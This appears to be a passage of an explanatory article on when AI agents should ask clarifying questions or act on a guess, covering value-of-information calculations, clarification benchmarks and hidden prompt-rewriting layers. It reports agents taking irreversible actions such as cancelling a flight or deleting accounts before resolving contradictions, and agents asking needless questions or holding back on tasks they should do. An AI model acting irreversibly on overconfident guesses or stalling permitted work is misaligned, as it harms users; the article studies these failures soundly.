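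The extra reporting may also distract the agent. Average task success was 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt and 27.0% with the two numbers. A difference that small could be chance, but Matsnev looked at tasks that only the simpler version solved and found that, with the two numbers, the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the goal was clear and little on the action.

### Giving detection to a separate agent

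If one model struggles to both notice missing information and do the task, an operator can give the two jobs to separate agents. Edwards and Schuster (2026) did this in *Ask or Assume?* for coding tasks based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They removed important information from the issue descriptions. One agent read the record of the work so far and looked for missing information, while another explored and edited the code.

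With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, while a single agent that could also ask questions solved 61.2%. An agent given the full issue solved 70.8%, according to a comment posted with the March version of *Ask or Assume?*, or 70.4%, according to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post based on the June revision. The blog post also reports that an agent with no way to ask solved 54.8%. Letting one agent ask therefore recovered about two-fifths of the loss from not having the full issue, and using a separate detector recovered nearly all of it.

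With Claude, the pair asked no questions on 31% of the tasks and solved 77% of those. The agent that couldn't ask did about as well on the same tasks, so the detector had mostly avoided questions the agent didn't need. Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of the tasks, and far more per task, and reached the same overall result of 69.4%.

On ClarifyCodeBench, the same design was only slightly better than asking the model directly, with an F1 of 27.3% against 25.3%. A likely reason is that a software repository gives the detector plenty to compare with the issue. In ClarifyCodeBench, both agents read only the same short problem statement.

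### Why noticing a gap doesn't repair it

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer long research questions by searching the web. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with a total of 463 ambiguous points. Each question is a chain of steps, and at each step the agent can search, ask a simulated user or answer. For instance, a description might fit several films, and choosing the wrong one spoils every later step.

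Tao and colleagues ran the agents with an ordinary prompt and again with one that warned them about ambiguity. The warning raised the average detection F1 across ten models from 45.3% to 64.9%. The share of questions with a correct final answer rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

Some of the newly noticed gaps probably didn't matter, because the agent would have guessed correctly. When agents guessed at ambiguous points without much searching, they were right 56.5% of the time.

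Almost 80% of the questions had two or three ambiguous points, and as The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching, they fail at asking* points out, one unresolved ambiguity can make the whole chain fail. If the points are independent, an agent that resolves each one 80% of the time will resolve all three only 51% of the time. Some failures have other causes. On questions with no ambiguity, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time and MiniMax-M2.7 only 43%.

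The agent also has to ask a useful question and use the answer correctly, so *Ambig-SWE* (2026) tests detecting, asking and using the answer as separate steps. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a program to "organize" a list. Both models tested noticed that the request was unclear. GPT-5 Coder immediately asked whether it meant sorting, and in which order, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and then about their ID, and took three turns to reach the order. In DiscoBench, the warning raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection F1 by 20 points, but a smaller share of its questions moved it on to the next step, and its final accuracy fell slightly.

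Agents that searched first and then asked got past 93.4% of the ambiguous points. Those that searched repeatedly and then guessed got past 51.9%, which is worse than guessing straight away. Tao and colleagues think these agents had often seen that there were several candidates but didn't ask about them. Each agent chose its own approach, so repeated searching may also have been more common at the harder points. Either way, an operator could add a rule that the agent asks if a search returns several candidates and the next search doesn't separate them.

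Finding more gaps helps little if they are minor. Liu and Erdelt gave database agents a list of possible questions before they started. Lists made by asking the model directly for questions raised scores by 2 to 7 points. Adding questions from sampled queries made almost no difference, because most of them concerned details that didn't affect the scores and the agents could ask only a few questions.

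### False alarms and misses

Benchmarks make false alarms look rarer than they would be in ordinary use, because benchmarks contain a larger share of incomplete requests. Suppose a detector catches 40% of incomplete requests and asks needlessly about 5% of complete ones. On the 419 incomplete and 80 complete tasks that Fang and colleagues used, it would ask roughly 168 useful questions and 4 needless ones. In an office where one request in twenty is incomplete, it would ask 20 useful questions and roughly 48 needless ones per 1,000 requests. A user who gets that many needless questions may stop reading the detector's questions carefully.

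The software around the model also affects detection. Fang and colleagues ran the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two coding tools. In Claude Code, it asked needlessly on 5% of the complete tasks and found 6% of the deleted details. In OpenHands, it asked needlessly on 32.5% and found 8%. CONTRA asked needlessly at the same rate as Claude Code but found 21%, so a better detector can find more missing details without asking more needless questions.

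Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, used 263 pairs of tasks to measure two errors: acting when the agent should hold back, and holding back when it should act. The agent should act on one task in each pair. The other is almost identical but has a problem, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right on 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should hold back. These models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

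Liu and colleagues found no sign that misses are rarer where a mistake would do more damage. Models held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only involved reporting. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested widely used coding agents on incomplete instructions for running software systems, and found that cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect. An operator shouldn't expect the model to be more careful with the deletion tool than with the search tool, and may need a stricter threshold for deletion.

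### What a preprocessor can't see

*Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a coding assistant that detects unclear prompts in the preprocessor. A classifier checks whether each prompt is clear enough. If it isn't, a second model asks a question before the assistant writes any code. This catches vague wording before the agent has done any work or harm.

Some gaps in an instruction appear only during the work. Fang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to "Add Brotli decoding support" to a software library. (Brotli is a way of compressing web pages.) The request looks complete, but the feature needs version 1.25 of another package, and the library allows version 1.21.1. Someone has to decide whether to raise the minimum version, warn users or let the feature silently do nothing on older systems. A detector that has read only the request can't detect the need for this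 decision.

In AgentAbstain, 63% of the problems were visible in the instruction or the list of tools, and the other 37% appeared only when the agent used a tool. Those shares reflect how Liu and colleagues designed the test, not how often each kind of problem occurs in practice. A preprocessor can raise false alarms that an agent would avoid, such as by flagging "old" as ambiguous when the company handbook defines it.

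A detector inside the agent has access to all this evidence but may not act on it. Among the AgentAbstain problems that came to light during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output. The agent may also notice a problem too late. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Several models cancelled the flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. By then, asking was of little use because the traveller had lost the seat. The operator can prevent this by requiring the agent to check for open questions, using everything it has found so far, before any call it can't undo.

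## Choosing between a guess and a question

An agent that finds a gap in its instructions doesn't always need to ask about it. The answer might not change what the agent does, and fixing a wrong guess sometimes takes less of the user's time than answering a question.

### The rule and where it comes from

An agent should ask when the *value of information* is greater than the cost of the question. The value of information is how much the expected loss falls if the agent learns the answer before it acts. To calculate it, the agent needs a probability for each reading, which it infers from the evidence, and a loss for each action under each reading. The calculation has four steps:

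1. For each action, multiply the loss under each reading by that reading's probability, and add up the results. The action with the lowest total is the best guess.
2. For each possible answer to the question, update the probabilities and find the lowest total again.
3. Average the totals from step 2, giving more weight to likelier answers.
4. Subtract that average from the lowest total in step 1.

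In symbols, with *r* for a reading, *a* for an action, *L* for the loss and *y* for an answer to question *q*:

VoI(q) = min<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r) L(a, r) − Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y | q) min<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r | y) L(a, r)

The agent asks if VoI(q) is greater than the cost of the question.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz applied similar reasoning to interfaces where either the user or a software assistant can take the next step. His assistant estimates the probability that the user has a certain goal, and it acts if that probability is above the point where acting and doing nothing have the same expected utility. It can also start a dialogue with the user, which has its own utilities.

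*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the rule into a procedure for language models. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, predicts how a user who wanted each one would answer a question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined answer. It then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question's value exceeds its penalty.

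### The manager's request in minutes

Suppose a question takes 3 minutes of the manager's time. Wrongly archiving the accounts or correcting their formatting takes 10 minutes to fix. Wrongly deleting them takes 2,000 minutes to fix, because someone has to rebuild the records by hand. These times are invented. The probabilities are the ones calculated earlier for an agent that found the retention policy and for an agent that found the customers' ticket asking for deletion.

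| Action | Expected loss with the policy (archive 0.80, delete 0.15, correct 0.05) | Expected loss with the ticket (archive 0.08, delete 0.90, correct 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.20 × 10 = 2 | 0.92 × 10 = 9.2 |
| Delete | 0.85 × 2,000 = 1,700 | 0.10 × 2,000 = 200 |
| Correct | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 3 | 3 |

With the policy, the best guess is to archive the accounts, with an expected loss of 2 minutes. Asking would take 3 minutes and save at most 2, so the agent should archive them and tell the manager that it has done so.

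The message to the manager helps keep the expected loss from this guess low. The figure of 10 minutes assumes that the manager notices a mistake quickly. If the manager wanted the phone numbers corrected and nobody noticed until the new billing system rejected them on Friday, the mistake might waste 600 minutes. Archiving would then have an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 600 = 31.5 minutes, and the agent should ask.

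With the ticket, the agent should ask even though it is 90% sure that the manager meant "delete". If it can't reach the manager, it should archive because that's easy to undo, even though there is only an 8% chance that the manager meant "archive".

A single confidence threshold therefore works badly. An agent that acts on any reading it is more than 85% confident in would ask in the policy case, which wastes a minute on average. In the ticket case it would delete the accounts and lose an expected 200 minutes.

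### How an undo changes the answer

Suppose the operator adds a recycle bin to the deletion tool, so that restoring the accounts takes 10 minutes. In the ticket case, the expected loss from deleting falls from 200 minutes to 1. The agent should then delete the accounts and say so. The same applies whenever undoing a wrong deletion takes less than 30 minutes, because the expected loss is then below the 3 minutes (0.10 × 30) lost by asking.

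If archiving and deleting are the only possible readings, the agent should archive without asking when the chance of "delete" is below 30%, with or without the recycle bin. With the recycle bin, it should ask between 30% and 70%, and delete above that. Without the recycle bin, it should ask between 30% and 99.85%, and delete above that.

Operators can therefore reduce the number of questions by making tools reversible, without improving the model. But the undo has to suit the task. If former customers ask a company to delete their data, keeping it in a recycle bin indefinitely doesn't fulfil their request. Restoring a deleted account also doesn't recall any emails that the deletion triggered.

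### Which question is worth asking

The agent can use the same calculation to compare questions. In the ticket case, it might ask, "Should I delete these accounts?" The answer has a 90% chance of being yes, which would leave no loss. If the answer is no, the agent would archive them and be right 80% of the time, for an expected loss of 2 minutes. The expected loss after asking is therefore 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 minutes, so the question is worth 9.2 − 0.2 = 9 minutes.

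If the agent instead asked whether the manager wanted the formatting corrected, the answer would almost certainly be no, and the agent would still have to choose between archiving and deleting. That question is worth only 0.2 minutes, so it isn't worth asking.

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained a neural network to rank questions in roughly this way, using about 77,000 posts from three technical help sites. For each candidate question, the network estimates how likely each answer is and how much that answer would improve the post. In one example, a user needs help with a setting on Ubuntu, and it is useful to ask which version they have. A question about their wifi card is poor because the answer wouldn't help solve the problem. Asking whether they have one exact version is also poor, because a no would rule out only that version. The method includes no penalty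 for asking, so it can rank questions but can't determine whether to ask one at all.

An answer can also be informative without being useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about the user's favourite airline would reveal something about the user, but only the arrival deadline affects the choice.

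### What a question costs

The 3 minutes in the example combine several penalties. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who oversees several agents, each missing one piece of information. The model has separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time spent answering and for each period that a task remains unfinished. An agent can also search for the answer, which adds another penalty. If it finds the answer before the person gets to the question, it withdraws the question and saves the answering time.

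Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose there's a 50% chance that the company handbook defines an "old" account, and a search finds the definition half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with a probability of 25%. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance and the third 10%. If a search takes 0.4 minutes and success saves a 3-minute question, the agent should search twice and then ask. (This leaves out the cost of delay.)

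Wang and colleagues show that an agent with more work it can do in the meantime may do better to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the work continues. They also prove that no ranking computed separately for each agent gives the best order for answering questions, since every question delays the others. In simulations, their own policy, which estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other, had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules. An agent that ignores the person's time whenever its own question is short will therefore underestimate how much it delays other agents.

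### When the numbers are wrong

The rule depends on accurate inputs, but some errors matter far more than others. The earlier calculation probably gave too little weight to correcting the formatting. With the adjusted probabilities of 0.63, 0.12 and 0.25, archiving has an expected loss of 3.7 minutes, so the agent should ask instead. An agent that used the original figures would wrongly archive, but it would lose an average of only 0.7 minutes more than if it had asked.

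Overconfidence about deletion is much more harmful. If the agent puts the chance of "delete" at 99.9% when the evidence supports only 90%, it calculates an expected loss of 2 minutes and deletes without asking. The real expected loss is 200 minutes. An operator could guard against this by capping the agent's probability at 99% for any action it can't undo. Deleting would then always have an expected loss of at least 20 minutes, so the agent would always ask.

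Dong and colleagues tested their procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using the 2025 models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedure matched or beat the best simpler policy in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the simpler policies for each condition. In a mixed test of animal guessing and diagnosis, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, Gemini scored 5.01 with the procedure and 3.65 with the best alternative.

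When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, however, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it can always choose not to ask. The model must therefore have overestimated the value of its questions. Its probabilities were also less accurate for diagnoses than for animals, and the penalty for a wrong diagnosis was ten times the penalty for a wrong animal.

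The answer to a question may also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a version of the rule for an agent that must accept or reject a change in a user's preferences. The agent should ask if its chance of guessing wrong is greater than the chance that the answer is wrong plus the burden of the question divided by the harm of a mistake. If a question takes 3 minutes, a mistake wastes 10 minutes and 5% of answers are wrong, the agent should ask when its best guess has more than a 35% chance of being wrong.

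That version assumes both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which isn't true of deletion. Suppose a hurried manager who doesn't want the accounts deleted still clicks "delete" 5% of the time. In the ticket case, this adds 0.10 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 10 minutes to the expected loss from asking and then obeying. The total is then 13 minutes, which is worse than archiving without asking. Asking is worthwhile only if the manager makes this slip less than about 3% of the time. A question that includes the number of accounts and a warning that deletion is permanent might keep the rate that low.

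The value of a question also depends on how the agent uses the answer. Huang and colleagues therefore measure it by running the same agent from the same point with and without the answer. A question is worth nothing if the agent ignores the answer, and its value is negative if the agent misuses it. In their tests of Qwen3-4B, a small model, asking according to the estimated value of information raised its score on a travel benchmark from 27% to 49% but lowered its score on another benchmark from 49% to 39%. Operators have reason to be wary of estimates that assume an ideal decision-maker.

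### What coding agents gain from asking

*Ambig-SWE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measures how much coding agents benefit from having their questions answered. It compares three settings on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In the full setting, the agent gets the original issue. In the hidden setting, it gets only a vague summary written by GPT-4o and cannot ask questions. In the interaction setting, it gets the same summary but can question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, who has the full issue and knows which files need changing.

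The interaction setting was meant to measure the benefit of answers, so its prompt required the agent to ask questions. Every model resolved significantly more issues than in the hidden setting. The largest gain was 74%, which would take an agent from resolving 20 issues in every 100 to about 35.

A separate test gave agents either the full issue or the summary and let them decide whether to ask. Three prompts encouraged questions to different degrees. An agent that always or never asks gets about 50% of these decisions right. The figures in the table are percentages.

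| Model and release date | Issues resolved when required to ask | Correct decisions, neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder (July 2025) | 46 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 41.8 | 74 | 74 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) | 39.6 | 60 | 84 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (October 2024) | 26.8 | 54 | 57 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | about 7 | 69 | 57 | 51 |
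| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | about 5 | 48 | 47 | 52 |

The two approximate figures are averages calculated from the results for issues where the agent did and didn't learn the file locations.

The models almost never asked questions when the prompt didn't mention them. Qwen 3 Coder didn't ask under any of the three prompts in the second test, yet it resolved the most issues when it had to ask. So a model's reluctance to ask is weak evidence of whether answers would help it. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may be readier to ask, but an operator should still test the model it uses.

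Answers didn't make up for everything missing from the summary. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their results in the full setting. Sonnet 4 reached only 61%, which means it resolved about 69% of the full issues. In the hidden setting, it explored the code at length and tried several solutions, so it had less to gain from answers.

Some answers may even have hurt performance. Qwen 3 Coder resolved 48% of the issues where it wasn't told which files to change and 40% of those where it was. When told, it tended to search for the files anyway. But it chose when to ask for file locations, so the issues where it asked may also have been harder.

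The gains in *Ambig-SWE* are probably larger than they would be with ordinary requests, because its summaries were written to leave out so much that a coding agent couldn't solve the issue. Real vague issues more often contain a code snippet or an error message.

Training can make a model more willing to ask, but it also sets how heavily a needless question counts against a missed one. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a version of Qwen2.5 with the same penalty for asking a needless question as for failing to ask about an ambiguous one. On questions about financial tables, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous ones and 26% of the clear ones. Only 16% of the questions were ambiguous, so about three in five of its requests for clarification were needless. Equal penalties might suit a model that answers questions about tables, but they don't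 suit an agent with a deletion tool, because a wrong deletion can do more harm than a needless question.

### How much an answer is worth for each kind of gap

Pu and colleagues measured the value of answers across a wider range of work. Their full benchmark has 285 incomplete tasks: 85 from the simulated software company described earlier, 100 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents use tools. As before, they classed a gap as outcome-critical if repeated runs all failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if all the runs succeeded.

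They then gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows the average results on MCP-Atlas for five models released in late 2025. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Gap | Success without questions | Success with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 94% | 94% |

The figure for outcome-critical gaps without questions is low largely because of how those gaps are defined. Nearly all the gains came from questions about outcome-critical gaps, and questions about benign ones achieved nothing. An agent that asks about every gap it detects therefore wastes much of the user's time.

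The benefit also varied by task type. On the simulated office tasks, the tool raised success rates by only 4 to 7 percentage points. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing.

Pu and colleagues also report the gain per question, which is the improvement in the overall score divided by the number of questions asked. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions, so it gained 0.07 points per question compared with Sonnet's 0.17.

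But a high gain per question can mean that an agent asks too rarely. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question on the office tasks, 0.24, but asked in only 18% of runs. Its success rate rose by 4.8 points, compared with 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.5, which asked more often. The rule depends on the value of the next question rather than the average so far, and an agent can raise that average by asking only the most obviously useful questions and skipping others that would still have been worth asking.

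### Telling the agent that the user is busy

Pu and colleagues tested whether agents take into account how disruptive a question would be by adding different descriptions of the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. One described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, and another described a very busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only if it would otherwise get something factually wrong. Only the description changed, and no real person was waiting or busy.

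| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average progress (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

With the busy executive, the agent asked less than half as many questions as with the supervisor and kept about two-thirds of the gain. It also cut back sensibly, asking about once per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was a supervisor, but about once every five runs when the gap was benign and the user was an executive.

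The differences between the rows give a rough idea of what extra questions are worth. Over 300 runs, a gain of one percentage point means three more completed tasks. If each question takes 3 minutes, the executive's 124 questions take about 7 minutes per extra task. Going from no description to a waiting supervisor adds 80 questions, which take about 35 minutes per extra task. Those 80 questions are worth asking only if a failed task loses more time than that.

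Describing the user is an easy but imprecise way to adjust an agent's behaviour. The word "busy" doesn't specify how many minutes of the user's time a question would take or how serious a mistake would be. An operator who writes that the user is busy should add a separate rule for actions that the agent can't undo.

### The objection that simulated users are too good

The simulated users in these experiments usually know the right answer, reply at once and don't mind being asked. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user can even name the files that need changing, which someone reporting a bug often couldn't do. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that real users may be less cooperative. Pu and colleagues don't account for the user's time. Dong and colleagues do, but they chose the penalty themselves and applied the same one to every question. Measuring the real burden on users requires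 data on how interruptions affect people.

Overly helpful simulated users can also spoil an agent's training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when an answer makes the user's true goal seem more probable. If the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, the model earns the reward without learning to ask well. The paper therefore uses a stricter simulated user that gives information only in reply to a specific, relevant question.

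The objection weakens some conclusions more than others. Suppose that a failed task wastes an hour and that tasks succeed at the rates measured on MCP-Atlas. An answer then saves an average of about 31 minutes for an outcome-critical gap, 4 for a divergent gap and none for a benign one. If real users helped only half as much, the first two figures would fall to about 16 and 2. A question that takes 3 minutes would still be well worth asking about an outcome-critical gap, but no longer about a divergent one. The evidence is therefore good enough to show which gaps are worth asking about, but not to determine exactly when an agent should stop asking.

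Simulated users can also be less helpful than real ones. Pu and colleagues' simulated user answers only questions about the missing details and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. When asked whether to archive or delete, the real manager volunteered that the accounts needed new phone-number formats for the billing system.

Even a perfect answer doesn't help if the agent misunderstands it. Among runs in which agents asked Pu and colleagues' simulated user a question, a judge model found signs of such misunderstanding in 8% to 30%, depending on the agent's model. An operator can check whether questions are useful by recording what the agent would have done without the answer and how often the answer changed the action. If the answers to a question almost never change the action, the agent should stop asking it.

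## Using a rewriting layer without changing the request

The rules for deciding whether to ask a question all assume that the agent has the user's own words. If a rewriting layer has replaced those words, the agent may be considering a request that the user never made.

### What rewriting layers do

Some rewriting layers expand short requests. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 to "generate a banana", and a language model first turned this into a description of a ripe, whole, unpeeled banana on a white background. Other layers normalise the wording, for example by translating it into English or replacing an unusual name with the usual one.

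Operators also use the layer to apply policy. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, ChatGPT rewrites image requests both to get better results from the image model and to enforce OpenAI's guidelines, for example by removing the names of public figures.

A layer can add personal context too. *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter for video search in WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. One user, whose history included articles from a chemistry journal known as "Angew", typed "anggwe". Without the rewriter, the top results were videos about a brand of electric bike. The rewriter changed the query to "angew", and research videos appeared near the top.

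### Four ways to distort a request

A rewrite can drop a constraint, add one, replace a term or shift the goal. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) reports examples of added constraints and replaced terms in rewritten search queries. The other two examples in the table come from WeChat.

| Distortion | Original query | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint | "Education account", after searches for one city's education bureau | "Education Bureau video account" | Without the city's name, that bureau's account fell out of the top six results |
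| Added constraint | How "taking over payments" works | The same question, about e-commerce platforms | The question was about personal finance |
| Replaced term | "Transfer" stock into a retirement account | "Rollover" stock into the account | The relevant document uses only "transfer" |
| Shifted goal | "Crepe cake" | A query that led to recipes | The user wanted videos of people eating it |

The education account is a borderline case because the city appeared only in the user's earlier searches. But the rewriter used those searches to add "Bureau" and left out the city, which was the most important detail.

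### How a definite order hides an open question

In the running example, the rewriting layer turned the manager's request into an order to permanently delete all accounts with no orders in the past 24 months. A rewriter that sees only the manager's sentence would write the same order whichever outcome the manager wanted, so the order is no evidence of what the manager meant. An agent that took this into account would keep the probabilities it had after finding the retention policy, which were 80% for archiving and 15% for deleting.

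But the agent takes the order for the manager's own words. It might assume that half of the managers who want accounts deleted would write "permanently delete", and that only one in 10,000 of those who want something else would write it by mistake. (These rates are invented.) Bayes' rule then gives deletion a probability of 0.15 × 0.5 ÷ (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.0001), or 99.9%. A wrong deletion takes 2,000 minutes to fix, so the agent calculates an expected loss of 2.3 minutes, less than the 3 minutes a question would take. It deletes the accounts without asking, and the real expected loss is 0.85 × 2,000, or 1,700 minutes.

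Detectors fail for the same reason. The order specifies an action, a cut-off and a deadline, so a model looking for ambiguities will find little to ask about, and if it samples several solutions, they will all delete the accounts. Capping the agent's probability at 99% for actions it can't undo would still make it ask. But if the rewriter had written "archive", the cap wouldn't apply, and the manager might not find out until Friday that the phone numbers were still wrong.

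### What hidden rewriting did to people's results

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested a hidden rewriting layer in two experiments. When developers send a prompt to DALL-E 3, GPT-4 rewrites it by default, usually by adding detail or restructuring it. Each participant randomly received one of three systems: the older DALL-E 2, which has no such layer, DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. Participants didn't know which system they had or that it might rewrite their prompts.

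In the first experiment, in December 2023, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target image as closely as possible. They had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and earned $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best image was in the top fifth. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and scored their similarity to the target with a neural network.

The second took place in the summer of 2025, when 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs. One brief asked for a logo for a family-owned brewery in Vermont, with a pine tree, hops and barley. A language model judged nearly 21 million pairs of logos, and the researchers converted its choices into quality scores.

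The table shows how far DALL-E 3 outscored DALL-E 2 with and without rewriting. The two tasks use different scales.

| Task | Advantage without rewriting | Advantage with rewriting | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an image | 0.0164 | 0.0069 | −58% (−76 to −40) |
| Design a logo | 0.8075 | 0.8337 | +3.2% (−5.6 to +12.1) |

Rewriting removed more than half of the newer model's benefit when people had a fixed target, and made no clear difference when they had an open brief. The loss was small in absolute terms, because the whole benefit in the image task was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it was still most of the improvement the operator had paid for.

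The fixed target probably explains much of the difference. Someone copying a photograph can see what is in it, but the rewriter can't. If the person describes a wooden table and the rewriter adds a vase, the result moves away from the target. An extra mountain in a brewery logo may do no harm and could even help. But the brief had some fixed parts, and a rewrite that left out the hops would have failed the client.

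Hidden rewriting may also make it harder for people to learn how to use a model. To measure this learning, Jahani and colleagues took prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. In the image task, this produced only 51% of the full benefit. Most of the rest came from people adapting to the newer model, for which they wrote prompts that were 24% longer. If a hidden layer changes every prompt, people can't tell whether a picture improved because of their own words or the rewriter's. DALL-E 3 gained slightly more from unaltered prompts written for DALL-E 2 (0.0084) than from prompts written for DALL-E 3 and then rewritten (0.0069), although that difference could be chance. In the logo task, adaptation accounted for only about 7% of the benefit, so rewriting had little learning to disrupt.

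The manager's request is more like the image task. Only one of the three readings is right, and the manager knows which one, but the rewriter doesn't.

The design has several limits. The image generators had no memory of earlier prompts, but in an ordinary chat a user could object to an unwanted vase and the system would still have the rest of the conversation. The hidden instruction reduced rewriting but didn't stop it, so the 58% may understate the harm. Both experiments covered a single upgrade of one kind of model, and a newer rewriter might add fewer unwanted details.

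The logo result is also less certain than the image result. Human raters often disagreed about which logo was better, so the researchers relied on the language model's judgments. Rewriting could plausibly have reduced the benefit by 5.6% or raised it by 12.1%.

### When rewriting helps a search

Many assistants rewrite a query before they search a collection of documents. Kotte tested this on 648 financial questions, 300 scientific claims and 50 questions about Covid-19. A small language model rewrote each query, with instructions to preserve the intent, improve clarity and add relevant context. Kotte then scored the top ten search results from 0 to 1, giving higher scores when relevant documents appeared nearer the top.

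Averaged over four versions of the search model, rewriting lowered this score by 9.0% for the financial questions and raised it by 5.1% for the Covid questions. It had no significant effect on the scientific claims. The loss on financial questions is well established, since all four versions got worse. The gain on Covid questions is less certain because there were only 50, and the gain isn't statistically significant after correcting for tests on three collections.

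Nearly all the rewrites, helpful or not, replaced at least one word. The effect seems to depend on whether the new word is closer to the wording of the documents. Changing "2019-nCoV", an early name for the Covid virus, to "COVID-19" raised one query's score from 0.32 to 0.87, because the documents mostly used the later name. Changing "transfer" to "rollover" lowered another query's score from 1 to 0. A rewriter given only the query cannot check which words the documents use.

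One remedy is a gate that predicts which rewrites will do harm and keeps the original query in those cases. Kotte built one from three measurements: the change in how many of the query's words appeared in the relevant documents, the share of new words, and the change in length. The table compares it with simpler policies for one search model.

| Collection | Never rewrite | Always rewrite | Gate | Rewrite only Covid questions | Perfect choice for every query |
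|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0.500 | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| Scientific | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.653 | 0.656 | 0.689 |
| Covid | 0.513 | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.559 | 0.594 |
| Average | 0.556 | 0.554 | 0.563 | 0.572 | 0.604 |

The gate did not significantly beat never rewriting on any of the three collections. On the financial questions, it caught 87% of the harmful rewrites, but about three in five of the rewrites it blocked would have done no harm. It performed this poorly even though it could compare each rewrite with the relevant documents, which a working search system would not have found yet.

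Rewriting only the Covid questions did better than the gate, but that policy was chosen after seeing the results. Before adopting such a policy, an operator would have to run its own comparison on queries and documents like its users'. The test queries were mostly well written, and Kotte expects rewriting to help more with messy ones.

The rewriter's instructions also affect the results. With the standard prompt, 35% of the rewritten financial questions got worse results. This fell to 24% when the prompt required the rewriter to keep all technical terms and add no constraints, and rose to 42% when the rewriter could expand the query freely. A strict prompt is therefore worth using, but the output still needs checking.

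Rewriting can also help a main model solve problems. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite What Matters*, trained a rewriter to improve questions in three stages: translating where useful, making the structure clearer, and resolving ambiguous references. They told it to preserve every fact, number and constraint. On maths problems in 11 languages, the rewriter raised a small model's accuracy from 65.2% to 73.9%. Translating every problem into English raised it to only 68.7%, helping greatly with Russian but making the results for Thai and Telugu worse.

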